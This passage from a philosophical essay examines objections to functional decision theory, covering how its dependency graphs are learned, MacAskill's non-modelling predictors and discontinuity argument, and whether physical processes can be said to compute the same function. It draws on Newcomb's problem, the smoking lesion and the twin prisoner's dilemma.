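FDT therefore handles both kinds of variable in one problem, and few people would want an arrow from her decision to the termites. But XOR blackmail is an easier case than the smoking lesion. Her tendency to pay and the termites have no common cause, and neither is evidence about the other before the letter arrives. They become correlated only because the blackmailer writes to her in some combinations of circumstances and not in others. An agent could reach the right answer without a graph by comparing the two policies using the probabilities she had before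 the letter came. That comparison doesn't help with the lesion, where the correlation exists before she has observed anything. XOR blackmail is a good argument against paying for good news, but it gives little support for leaving out the arrow from the output to the cancer.

### Where the graph comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their formula "rests on shakier philosophical foundations" than the one for CDT, because learning the graph is still an open problem. Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure whether his method can be extended satisfactorily to subjunctive dependence within his framework.

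MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) argue in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that a CDT agent can, in principle, learn what she needs to know from a randomised trial, but an FDT agent cannot. The CDT agent finds people sufficiently like herself who face the same choice, assigns them acts at random, and records the results. The assignment has to come from outside the situation, so that a predictor could not have foreseen it. In the smoking case, the people told to smoke would get cancer no more often than the others, so she could leave the arrow from smoking to cancer out of her causal graph. An FDT agent would need to know what happens when a fixed mathematical function returns something other than what it does return, and no experimenter can make it do that. MacDermott and colleagues call this an "epistemic problem" for FDT and think that solving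 it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by pointing out that it takes its graph as an input "in the same way" that CDT does. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to FDT merely because it needs a graph. CDT's formula doesn't produce its own arrows either, and a CDT agent who wrongly believed that smoking causes cancer would also refrain in the smoking lesion. But the theories still differ in how disagreements about their graphs can be settled. People who disagree about whether smoking causes cancer can agree on a trial that would settle it, but they have no such procedure for settling whether a prediction or a cancer depends on a function's output, which is the point in dispute when Newcomb's problem is compared with the smoking lesion.

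### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues make FDT's formula more precise. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable is paired with a second variable that represents the mechanism behind it. For a decision, this second variable is the agent's decision rule, which determines how she would act on each observation. In their graph for Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism that produces the prediction. A CDT agent intervenes on the decision, while an FDT agent intervenes on the decision rule, in a graph whose arrows stand for logical as well as physical dependence. This defines FDT for any given graph, but it includes no rule for drawing the logical arrows.

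For physical variables, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give a procedure for recovering a mechanised graph from experiments. To test whether one variable directly affects another, an experimenter fixes all the rest, varies the first, and watches the second. For example, a mouse on an icy floor learns to go left or right for cheese. If moving the cheese to the other side leads the mouse to adopt a different decision rule, the graph gets an arrow from the placement of the cheese to that rule. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the correct graph if the experimenter can set each variable, but an experimenter cannot set the output of a fixed function.

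This would matter less if physical arrows were enough to separate the predictor from the lesion, and they may be. MacDermott and colleagues observe that the physical and logical graphs for Newcomb's problem are the same. A version of CDT that chose a decision rule and did not update on observations would therefore take one box without relying on logical dependence.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, compares the two problems using purely causal models that include a variable for the decision theory each person follows. In the Newcomb model, an arrow runs from that variable to the prediction. In the smoking model, it can affect cancer only by affecting whether the person smokes. Sjölander then asks how well a population would do if a policy-maker got everyone to follow a given theory. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 in the boxes, EDT does better than CDT in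 Newcomb's problem if moving everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the chance of a two-box prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Under Sjölander's assumptions, any other theory that makes everyone take one box, which would include FDT, does as well as EDT.

An experiment could test for this arrow. If the predictor relies on body language or brain activity, which a person's way of deciding can influence, then teaching people a new decision theory should change the predictions. If it relies only on age, sex and education, the predictions should stay the same, in which case CDT does better. Sjölander does not derive the arrow but includes it as the most natural reading of the story.

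However, the experiment changes people's function, as Casper's test with new source code does, whereas an FDT agent imagines only a different output. The two approaches produce the same arrows for Newcomb's predictor and the lesion, but not for the twin prisoner's dilemma. Reprogramming one twin has no effect on the other, so the experiment would reveal no arrow between them, and an agent who relied on it would defect. FDT's recommendation to cooperate requires that arrow.

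One alternative is to drop the dependency graph and use only probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues describe an updateless version of EDT that does this. It ignores what the agent has observed and chooses the decision rule that would be the best news, so it recommends one-boxing and cooperating with a twin. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers regard as questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion. If they are right, FDT would need a dependency graph mainly to justify smoking.

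## Predictors that read genes, nationality or past behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate how their predictor works, so it is easy to see why they treat it differently from a lesion. But a predictor could be accurate without modelling anyone's reasoning, and an FDT agent's dependency graph must treat such a predictor either like theirs or like a lesion. The philosopher MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most possible predictors are of this kind, and that FDT therefore recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem.

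### Nationality, past behaviour and a green box

MacAskill describes three such predictors. The first knows only whether the agent is Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take both. The second knows how she has acted before. The third paints the transparent box green because it knows that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle not to pick the box up. None of them runs anything like her algorithm, and their forecasts need to be only a little better than chance to create a Newcomb problem.

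MacAskill says that FDT, on its most natural reading, treats the success of these predictors as mere statistical correlation, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. Counting similar algorithms would not help, because a predictor who knows only that the agent is Scottish isn't running an algorithm similar to hers. FDT's proponents, however, offer one-boxing as a main reason to accept the theory. MacAskill doubts that the case for one-boxing ever depended on whether the predictor was running a simulation or "just using some other way to predict what I'd do".

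Whether he is right about FDT's advice depends on how its proponents word their test. The abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* refers to "multiple implementations of the same mathematical function", and none of the three predictors implements the agent's function. But *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes a broader wording from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which an agent who imagines her function *d* behaving like a different one must also imagine that "all predictors of *d* predict as if *d* behaved like" the other. This seems to cover every predictor of the function, whatever its method. If someone who forecasts her act from her nationality counts as a predictor of her function, she should take one box.

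Past behaviour is the hardest of the three cases for MacAskill's argument. A predictor that has watched the agent play the same game many times, and expects her to do the same again, is much like the scribe who copies a calculator's output. If her earlier choices came from the same function with the same inputs, a different output would have produced a different record. But if the predictor has only seen her decide whether to keep promises, its record shows what her function returned for other inputs. FDT does not settle whether those outputs also change when she imagines a different output for the current input.

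A reader commenting on *Did EDT get it right all along?* (Treutlein 2017), a post defending EDT, draws a similar distinction. Suppose the predictor studied the agent ten years ago. If it worked out what she would have done at that time in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the reader thinks the dependence is broken and she should now take both boxes. If it worked out what she would have done in the problem she now faces, the reader thinks she should take one, because she can't tell whether she is real or the version of herself that the predictor imagined. The two predictors could have studied the same person on the same day and have equally good records, differing only in the question they asked about her.

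If the agent can't stop herself from picking up the green box, her function's output no longer controls her act, so no theory's advice will make a difference. If instead she likes green and weighs that against the money, the predictor must have judged how she would weigh it. "She loves green, so she will take it" is a crude model of her reasoning, and a crude model can be enough for an FDT agent to take one box. MacAskill's claim is therefore most secure for the nationality predictor.

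### Evidential and functional Newcomb problems

Abram Demski, a self-described supporter of FDT, commented on a draft of the critique that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill replied that FDT would then lose much of its motivation. In comments on the published version, Demski distinguished evidential from functional Newcomb problems. Roughly, a problem is evidential if the agent's act is evidence about the prediction, and functional if the prediction depends on the output of her function.

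Newcomb's original problem is both evidential and functional, but a version with two transparent boxes is only functional. In the transparent version, the predictor fills box B only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone after seeing the money in it. Once she has seen the million, her choice is no further evidence about whether it is there, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, while an FDT agent still takes only box B. Demski reasons that there should also be problems that are evidential but not functional, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer not to one-box in them.

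This is a reasonable answer for the nationality predictor. If it fills box B for every Scot, a Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong. But the answer weakens the popular argument for FDT that one-boxers end up richer. They are richer on average in the nationality problem too, because most of them are Scots, and an FDT agent can't treat that as a reason to take one box. To justify taking one box in the original problem, the agent therefore has to add that one-boxers are richer because of how they decide.

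Demski also concedes that FDT seems to two-box "more than we would like". He is happy to treat MacAskill's cases as extra requirements on an account of what changes when the function's output changes. FDT's supporters could first make sure the theory one-boxes against strong predictors, then try to extend this to more cases. That is hard to reconcile with the distinction he has just drawn, because if the nationality problem isn't functional, two-boxing is correct and there is nothing to fix. Supporters who revise the account until it recommends one-boxing more often are choosing what counts as dependence by the verdicts it gives.

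Demski also suggests that a prediction based on nationality may depend partly on the agent's decision after all. Suppose that 10% of Scots grew up with a particular fairy tale, and that the tale is part of the reason a certain Scot takes both boxes. When she imagines deciding to take one box, perhaps she should imagine the others who grew up with the tale doing so too. That would change the statistics the predictor relies on, though he notes that a 10% change might not be enough to change its forecast.

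If the predictor fills the box for Scots only when most of them take one box, raising the share who do so from 60% to 70% makes no difference, but raising it from 45% to 55% is worth $1,000,000. With Newcomb's payoffs, she should take one box if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that the fairy-tale readers determine whether most Scots do. She therefore needs to know how the Scots came to differ from the English to tell whether the nationality problem is functional, and MacAskill's description leaves this out.

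### What a gene can carry

Caspar Oesterheld described a gene predictor in *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*. In his thought experiment, a study has found that most people who take both boxes in problems like Newcomb's have a certain gene, and that one-boxers don't. The predictor looks at the agent's DNA and puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she lacks the gene. Oesterheld pointed out that it does little more than convert genes into money. Without the predictor, the causal diagram looks just like the one for Yudkowsky's chewing-gum problem. Oesterheld nevertheless presumed that most readers would take one box, and asked why they would still chew the gum.

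The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, says that FDT is supposed to recommend taking both boxes here, since nothing the agent decides affects whether she has the gene. The blogger says the same of a predictor that checks whether she had a professor who two-boxed. Both verdicts follow if the predictor must run or represent her function. The professor case is less clear if the professor taught her to reason. The professor's choice may then have been an output of the function she now uses, so when she imagines that function giving a different output, she might also have to imagine the professor choosing differently, as she might with the readers of the fairy tale.

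Oesterheld's readers raised a similar doubt about the gene, which depends on how the predictor chose the gene to check. If it picked one at random and the gene just happens to correlate with two-boxing, the agent's way of deciding has no influence on what the predictor looks for. But suppose it surveyed the population and picked the most common gene among two-boxers. According to Treutlein, Wei Dai, who proposed a relative of FDT called updateless decision theory, argued that an agent could then have a reason to take one box. If everyone who decides as she does takes both boxes, genes that lead people to decide that way will correlate with two-boxing, and the predictor may check for one of them. If they all take one box, it will check for something else. The output of her decision function therefore helps determine which gene the predictor checks for.

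A third possibility is that the predictor works out what reasoning the gene will produce and what choice that reasoning will lead to. One of Oesterheld's readers concluded that such a gene predictor is no different from the one in Newcomb's problem. The DNA then describes the agent, and the predictor calculates her choice from it much as it would from her source code.

These distinctions give FDT's supporters a better reason to treat the survey and the lesion differently than just that one involves a predictor. The predictor checks a gene because two-boxers have it. If two-boxers had a different gene, the predictor would check that one instead. The lesion causes cancer through its effects on the body, and would do so even if no smoker had it. So if a whole group of people decided differently, the predictor might check a different gene, but the same lesion would still be dangerous.

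Whether the survey tracks her reasoning also depends on whom it covered. Another reader argued that a large study is like a simulation only if its subjects resemble the agent in what they know and how they decide. If most of them acted on impulse, and she has thought carefully about the problem and read the results, their choices are weak evidence of what she will choose. Oesterheld replied that the researchers could tell their subjects that a study already existed, which would put them in her position. Still, it is easy to imagine a gene that predicts impulsive choices, but hard to imagine one that predicts the conclusions of careful reasoners 99% of the time unless it shapes how they reason. MacAskill may be right that most methods of prediction don't involve modelling, but few of those methods could match the accuracy of Newcomb's predictor with people who think the problem through.

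### A program that checks for the lesion

Bentham's Bulldog also considers whether FDT's supporters could define dependence using probabilities. An agent would then ask how well off she would expect to be if she learned that her algorithm returns a given act. Learning that it returns "take one box" would make her think she probably lacks the gene, so she would take one box against the gene predictor. By the same reasoning, she would give up smoking. The blogger identifies this proposal as updateless EDT. It gives the same answer about smoking that FDT's supporters count against EDT.

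One repair is to let her count only what she would learn about other algorithms. Since cancer isn't an algorithm, she could then smoke. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a case in which the lesion is harmless, but a program checks whether each person has it. If someone does, the program damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her algorithm's output is evidence about the program's output, so under the repaired rule she should refrain, even though smoking is still harmless.

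The case defeats the repair but not the original definition, because a program that looks for a lesion isn't computing her decision function. FDT's supporters can say that she should smoke, but they can't say that any algorithm whose output correlates with hers is similar enough to count. They need some measure of the relevant similarity. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the measure can't be the correlation between the two algorithms' decisions, or an irrelevant similarity such as whether two agents make similar jokes, and doubts that any other measure exists. This is a more serious problem for Newcomb's predictor than for the lesion, because the predictor presumably isn't running an exact copy of the agent's algorithm.

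The current wordings lead to different advice in these cases. The table assumes that the predictor randomly chose which gene to read and that the Scots have no shared way of deciding.

| What the forecast or harm relies on | If something must compute her function | If an accurate record of a fact about her is enough | If her function's output must help explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her nationality | Take both | Take one | Take both |
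| Her past choices in the same game | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Her love of green | Take both | Take one | Depends on how the predictor judged its effect on her |
| A gene | Take both | Take one | Take both |
| A program's check for the lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |

The middle wording is too broad, because under it FDT would stop recommending smoking as soon as something records the lesion. The other two wordings differ on past choices, and the one that requires an explanation fits the scribe example better.

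### Inspecting the lesion or simulating the thinking

Perfect correlations make the contrast starker. The post *Counterfactuals* compares a perfect predictor with a lesion that all smokers have and nobody else has. The lesion lies outside the core of the brain and influences the core by sending hormones. Everyone who smokes or takes both boxes gets a small gain and a big loss.

Now suppose that the lesion works through the smoker's thoughts. It makes her want to smoke, and she reflects that smoking doesn't cause cancer, so she does. A predictor could forecast this by checking for the lesion or by simulating her thoughts. If she follows FDT, she imagines the forecast changing with her decision when the predictor simulates her thoughts, but not when it checks for the lesion.

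A follower of EDT will object that the predictor's method makes no difference to how anyone fares, since everyone who chooses the modest option avoids the big loss either way. The FDT agent can reply that smoking doesn't cause the lesion, so her chance of having it is the same whatever she decides. But this assumes that her decision could change while the lesion stayed the same, which never happens if the correlation is perfect.

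But this objection applies to perfect simulators as well as lesions. A perfect simulator starts from the state of the agent's brain, and the same state would never produce a different decision. Whenever an FDT agent imagines deciding differently, she imagines something that could not have happened given her physical state. The objection is therefore a general argument for EDT's way of reasoning, and someone who rejects that reasoning in Newcomb's problem has no new reason to accept it in lesion cases.

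Treutlein's Coin Flip Creation problem isolates the predictor's method more cleanly. The predictor flipped a coin on the day it created the agent. If the coin landed heads, the predictor built her to take one box in this problem and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it landed tails, the predictor built her to take both boxes and left the opaque one empty. She doesn't know how the coin landed. An EDT agent takes one box, which Treutlein thinks is right. An FDT agent takes both, because the coin flip doesn't depend on her decision function.

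In the second version, the predictor flips the coin and builds her as before, but then simulates her decision and fills the box according to the result. The simulation always agrees with the coin, so the probabilities and payoffs are the same as in the first version. Treutlein expected updateless decision theory to switch to one-boxing, and by its own rule FDT should switch too. He found it confusing that the best decision should change when the correlation between decision and payoff does not.

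A reader defended two-boxing in the first version by imagining three teachers, one each for CDT, EDT and the family of theories that includes FDT. Each teacher raises one child whose coin came up heads and one whose coin came up tails. Whatever the teachers say, one of each teacher's pupils gets the million and the other doesn't, so the reader concluded that the coin determines who gets it. Treutlein answered that the predictor could have built the tails children so that no argument for one-boxing would ever convince them. The coin would then have its effect partly through their failure to be convinced.

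The teachers show that no theory earns its followers more in either version. In the second, each teacher still has one rich pupil and one poor one, although FDT now recommends one-boxing. FDT's supporters usually defend the theory by how well its followers do, but that can't explain why its advice should change between the versions. They could reject both versions as tests, since, as another reader pointed out, the predictor could not put an agent who always one-boxes into the problem. If they accept the versions, they must justify the change by the simulation alone.

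### The discontinuity argument

MacAskill argues that there is no sharp line between statistical regularities and predictions, so FDT's advice must switch at an arbitrary point. In the first of his two versions of the argument, he adds another agent to a causal process.

1. A physical process S, such as a lesion, tends to cause people to take one box and also tends to cause the opaque box to contain money.
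2. If S does this without any predictor, FDT recommends taking both boxes.
3. If another agent inspects S, sees that it will make someone take one box, and fills the box for that reason, FDT presumably recommends taking one.
4. Between these cases are agents who understand little or only part of what they are doing.
5. FDT's advice must therefore switch at some level of understanding.
6. It is arbitrary for the right choice to depend so heavily on whether S exerts its influence through another agent, or on how sophisticated that agent is.

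FDT's supporters can reject the third premise. An agent who looks for S and consults a table of statistics is a gene predictor, and adding such an agent doesn't make FDT recommend taking one box. The premise is plausible only if the agent works out how S will lead the person to reason. The agent would be doing the same kind of calculation as Newcomb's predictor, and whether it understands the calculation's purpose doesn't matter, because a machine that understood nothing could carry it out.

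MacAskill's other version changes the process itself.

1. At one end of a sequence, S is a simple physical process, and FDT recommends taking both boxes.
2. At the other end, S is a predictor making predictions, and FDT recommends taking one.
3. Each step makes S slightly more complicated and more like an agent, so neighbouring cases differ only by a tiny physical change.
4. FDT's advice must therefore switch between two neighbouring cases.
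5. It is very implausible that such a tiny change should affect whether an agent ought to take one box.

This version is harder to answer because FDT's supporters accept the verdicts at both ends. Demski replies that other theories have thresholds too. An agent should choose an act with an expected value of 1 over one with an expected value of 0.999, yet a very small change could reverse the order. CDT also has to switch verdicts somewhere between two problems with the same correlations but different causal structures. He concludes that MacAskill's real complaint can't be about discontinuity unless MacAskill finds EDT and CDT equally implausible.

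The comparison with 0.999 and 1 covers only switches between acts that are almost equally good, where choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing. If dependence is all or nothing, the switch in MacAskill's sequence is much larger. Taking one box is $1,000 worse than taking both just before the switch, and could be $979,000 better just after it.

Demski's comparison with CDT is stronger, because small physical changes can have large causal effects. Cutting a millimetre out of a lamp's wire can make it pointless to press the switch, and nobody thinks CDT is arbitrary for changing its recommendation, because the lamp no longer lights. Demski's reply therefore shows that a sudden change in recommendation is acceptable if some fact that matters to the choice changes at that point. FDT's supporters still need to identify such a fact in MacAskill's sequence, where the correlation between the agent's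 act and the money can stay the same throughout.

They could instead say that dependence comes in degrees. Suppose that changing her output from "take both" to "take one box" raises the chance of a full box by an amount that grows gradually from 0 to 98 percentage points as S becomes more like a predictor. She should take one box as soon as this amount exceeds 0.1 percentage points. The two acts are equally good at that threshold, so the switch is no more of a problem than any other in expected-utility theory. But it comes very early in the sequence, when S still looks much more like a lesion than a predictor. Someone who defends FDT in this way must be sure that the dependence in the smoking lesion is zero or very close to it.

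Under a more pragmatic version of FDT, the advice does switch, and more than once. The agent follows CDT unless she can find and exploit a match between her decision process and something else in the world. Two things match, roughly, if they work the same way once their inputs and outputs are relabelled. She takes both boxes against predictors that read her nationality or a fixed gene, because she finds no such match, and one box against a simulator. But if she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, her best policy is to take one box if she is and both if she isn't, so the advice switches back for the most capable agents.

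This explains what the switches have in common, but some of the verdicts are doubtful. Suppose the predictor is a shrewd person with a good instinct for who will take one box. On the pragmatic account, the agent should usually take both, because gut instinct is too limited to recognise a subtle policy. Yet if the person's instinct responds to the agent's reasoning and is right 60% of the time, taking one box is worth $600,000 on average and taking both is worth $401,000. To justify taking both, the agent would have to be nearly certain that the person was responding to something other than her reasoning, such as her accent or her clothes.

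### How sure an agent has to be

An agent often won't know how a predictor works. Suppose, in an example not taken from the writers above, that the predictor either modelled her reasoning with 99% accuracy or checked a fixed gene that has nothing to do with her function's output. Let *c* be her credence, or degree of confidence, that it modelled her reasoning, and let *g* be the chance that the box is full if it checked the gene.

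| Output of her function | If the predictor modelled her (credence *c*) | If it checked a gene (credence 1 − *c*) |
|---|---|---|
| "Take one box" | $990,000 | *g* × $1,000,000 |
| "Take both" | $11,000 | *g* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

Taking one box gains her $979,000 in the first case and costs her $1,000 in the second, whatever *g* is. She should therefore take one box if *c* × $979,000 > (1 − *c*) × $1,000, which holds when *c* is above about 0.1%. At a credence of 1%, taking one box is an expected $8,800 better. If the model would be right only 51% of the time, she needs a credence above 5%.

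This weakens MacAskill's claim that FDT recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems. His claim may be true if we count the possible methods of prediction and tell the agent which one she faces. But under FDT, an agent who knows only that the predictor has an excellent record should take both boxes only if she is about 99.9% sure that it hasn't modelled her, and few people would be that sure.

The same arithmetic makes smoking harder to justify. Suppose that the agent's function certainly controls whether she smokes, and let *c* now be her credence that her chance of cancer depends on the function's output as strongly as Newcomb's prediction does. She should refrain once *c* exceeds about 0.1%, so an FDT agent must be almost certain that there is no such dependence before she smokes. She might have ordinary doubts about biology, such as a suspicion that smoking is harmful after all, which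 would worry a CDT agent just as much. But she might also doubt FDT's account of dependence. If she thought there was one chance in 500 that sharing a common cause with the cancer was enough for dependence, and she included that doubt in her calculation, she would refrain from smoking.

In the first example, the agent is uncertain about a matter of fact. The predictor either simulated her or sequenced her DNA, and its records could show which. In the middle of MacAskill's sequence, however, an agent could know every physical detail of S and still not know whether to say that it models her reasoning. If some further fact settles this, she can assign it a probability and calculate as before, but otherwise she has nothing to assign a probability to.

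Someone who knows that a hill is exactly 300 metres high may hesitate to call it a mountain, but she isn't uncertain about the hill itself. She can't sensibly use a 50% chance that it is "really" a mountain in an expected-value calculation unless someone has first fixed what the word means. An FDT agent could likewise adopt a convention about what counts as modelling her, but that choice might then decide whether she should give up $1,000. MacAskill thinks this problem extends beyond the middle of the sequence. He argues that there is no fact about which algorithm any physical process is running until someone interprets its inputs and outputs, and that this is true even of a predictor that simulates the agent in full.

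## When two processes compute the same function

If MacAskill is right that no fact determines which algorithm a physical process runs, FDT has trouble even with a predictor that fully simulates the agent. His objection concerns algorithms, but Yudkowsky and Soares define dependence in terms of functions, so separating the two helps in judging the objection.

### Functions, algorithms and physical processes

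A function specifies only which output goes with each input, while an algorithm is a step-by-step method for finding that output. Adding 6288 and 1048 column by column and counting up 1048 times from 6288 are different algorithms for the same function. A physical process, such as the turning of gears, implements an algorithm when its stages correspond in the right way to the algorithm's steps. Philosophers, more than mathematicians, have to work out what counts as "the right way". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* entry, the mathematical theory of computation defines algorithms precisely but does not explain what makes a physical system run one.

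The difference between a function and an algorithm can affect what an FDT agent should imagine. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes two machines that output 0 whatever number they receive. The first does nothing else, while the second checks whether the number is prime before outputting 0. They compute the same function by very different algorithms. Suppose the second machine output 1 when it received the number 7. If sharing a function is enough to link the machines, the first must output 1 as well. If they would have to share an algorithm, the first might still output 0, because perhaps only the test for primes had a different effect, and the first machine contains no such test.

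FDT's definition supports the first answer. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes implementations of the same function as having identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons". By this definition, an agent who calculates expected payoffs and another who follows a childhood rule implement the same function if the rule recommends the same act as the calculation in every possible problem, even if it is a coincidence that she was taught that rule.

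### The foreign calculator

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country. The foreign one is identical except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. If the sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer, so the two run different algorithms. If people in that country put the sign in front of positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact decides between these descriptions. A predictor's simulation also ends in some physical state, and that state means "one box" only under an interpretation. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends taking one box under some interpretations and taking both under others.

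A reader of the critique replied that the agent doesn't have to choose an interpretation. If she outputs "two-box" and the simulation outputs "deux boîtes", she can compare that pair of outputs with the pair "one-box" and "une boîte". She and the simulation also differ in weight and power consumption, but that doesn't matter to this problem. The reply seems right about the calculators. Whatever the minus sign means, anyone who sees one display can work out the other, and if the sum had been 3159, both displays would have been different. In Newcomb's problem, the state in which the simulation ends determines whether the predictor puts money in the box, and the agent has to pair those end states with her acts.

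But the reply lets her relabel outputs, and MacAskill also worries that this will make too many processes count as running her algorithm. Most accounts of physical computation require only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, and there can be many such mappings. Suppose the process underlying part of the US economy happened to mirror her algorithm. When she imagined taking both boxes, she would have to imagine a different economy as well. Taking one box is normally $979,000 better for her, but if she preferred the economy that went with taking both by more than that amount, she should take both according to FDT, even though the economy is plainly irrelevant to her choice. In comments on the critique, Demski agrees that a successful account should not have this result.

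### Rocks, clocks and dials

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that would make the problem far worse. He claimed that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, which is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table of rules for moving between them. Chalmers sets out the argument using a rock and a machine that alternates between states A and B.

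1. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages, and call the rock's conditions during them s1 to s7.
3. Define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6".
4. Under these definitions, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine's table requires.
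5. The same method works for any other object that never repeats a state, and for any other machine of this kind.

If implementation requires no more than this, a rock, a lesion or a tumour can implement every step of an agent's deliberation about the boxes. An FDT agent who imagined making a different decision would then have to imagine all these objects behaving differently.

Chalmers answers that the rock reproduces only a single run of the machine. To implement the machine, the rock would have to move to B whenever it was in A, however it got there. But in slightly different surroundings, it might have moved from A to some other state. The rock must also satisfy the rules that the run never used. If one such rule is that C leads to D, the rock must have a state corresponding to C that would have led to a state corresponding to D.

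Chalmers proves that even a simple object implements every automaton that takes no input, provided it contains a clock and a dial. A clock here is any part that reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial is any part that stays in whichever of many positions it starts in. Fewer objects implement automata that take inputs, because an object must respond correctly even to inputs it never receives. Putnam accepted that his result does not extend to these automata, and claimed only that any object with the right inputs and outputs also has the right internal workings. Chalmers finds that this is nearly true. If an object responds correctly to every input and also has a dial and a record of its past inputs, it implements every automaton that responds in the same way. With those additions, the simple machine that outputs zero implements the prime-tester. To avoid this result, Chalmers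 requires separate parts of the automaton's state to correspond to separate physical regions, with the right dependencies among them. Very few objects meet this condition for a complex automaton.

FDT may not need so strict a condition. If sharing a function is enough, it doesn't matter that the simple machine counts as a prime-tester, since the two compute the same function. FDT needs only that a process would have given the right outputs for other inputs. This requirement already excludes rocks, and probably the economy too, because a match found by searching through past prices would be like Putnam's match with the rock. A process that matched the agent's function on every input by coincidence would still count, but nobody has a reason to expect one.

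Philosophers of mind disagree about whether unused responses like these should matter. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, namely that over a finite period every open system goes through the same series of states as an automaton running a program. This could trouble someone who thinks that running the right program is enough to have a mind, because it is hard to see how responses a brain never gives could affect what a person experiences now. It is much less of a problem for FDT, which is about what would be different if an agent decided otherwise and so needs a match that covers more than what actually happens.

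Chalmers's account leaves FDT with the problem of identifying an agent's decision function. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, objects that a single system can implement several automata at once. An agent's brain presumably computes many functions too. One gives an act for every choice she could ever face, and another covers only choices about money. A predictor might match the second but not the first. An account of implementation can establish that her brain computes both, but not which is her decision function.

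### How much has to match

The choice of standard also decides what an FDT agent should do about the lesion. Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. In this situation, an agent's decision function returns either "smoke" or "refrain", and the lesion is either present or absent. If we relabel "present" as "smoke" and "absent" as "refrain", the lesion matches the function's output in every person. So if relabelling is acceptable for the foreign calculator, and a match on one output is enough, the lesion is an instance of the agent's decision function and she should not smoke.

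A stricter standard would require both processes to take the same steps in the same order. This excludes the lesion, but it also excludes almost every predictor anyone could build. A psychologist who had read everything the agent had written about decision theory might predict her choice very well without going through her deliberation. Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT "falls silent" about Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. Requiring only the same function is less strict, but a predictor that is wrong once in a hundred times still computes, strictly speaking, a slightly different function from hers.

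An account of computation that allows for mistakes might help here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mechanistic account, in which a computer is a mechanism with the job of processing its inputs by certain rules. If it malfunctions, it has failed to compute what it should have, whereas on a purely causal account like Chalmers's, it has computed something else. On the mechanistic account, a predictor could have the job of computing the agent's function and sometimes do it badly, while a lesion has no such job. But a gene predictor also has the job of forecasting the agent's choice, so FDT's supporters would have to say more precisely which job counts.

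Bentham's Bulldog describes a case that raises another problem for the coarse standard. An agent is in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin who was psychologically identical to her at every moment before the choice. The twin defects, and the agent isn't basing her choice on the twin's. Bentham's Bulldog asks what she has most reason to do given all the facts, including ones she doesn't know. Since the twin defects, the payoffs used earlier give her $1,000 if she defects and nothing if she cooperates, so she should defect. But if she defects, the two have run the same algorithm, and FDT recommends cooperating with someone who runs the same algorithm. If she cooperates, their choices differ, so they have run different algorithms and she should have defected.

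The paradox arises only if her choice helps determine whether the two algorithms are the same. FDT's supporters can deny that it does. Two people who correctly compute the same function from the same input can't choose differently. If two people choose differently, their inputs were different, something interfered with one of them, or they never shared a function. But supporters can give this answer only if sharing a function involves more than making the same choice on this occasion. They therefore have a reason unrelated to smoking to reject the coarse standard.

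Another approach is to write the instances into the decision problem. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) treats a problem as a computer program that takes the agent's policy, her rule for choosing acts, and returns a payoff. In the program for Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the policy to make its forecast, and the agent later runs it again to choose. In the program for the twin prisoner's dilemma, both players run it, and the payoff is 10 if the policy is to cooperate and −5 if it is to defect. The agent tries every policy and picks the one with the highest payoff, so she takes one box and cooperates. She doesn't need a separate test of dependence, because the program already specifies where her policy runs.

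Writing the problem as a program makes FDT's calculations much easier to follow, but the best policy depends on how the program is written. One programmer might assign the lesion at random and then run the policy to find out whether the agent smokes, which makes smoking the best policy. Another might run the policy first and assign the lesion to anyone whose policy is to smoke, which makes refraining best. FDT's supporters want the first program, but only the second reproduces a perfect correlation between smoking and the lesion. To get both that correlation and the result that smoking is best, a programmer would have to let the lesion influence which policy runs, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their own model. The programmer therefore has to decide what the lesion does and does not match before writing the program.

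### Changing the payoffs

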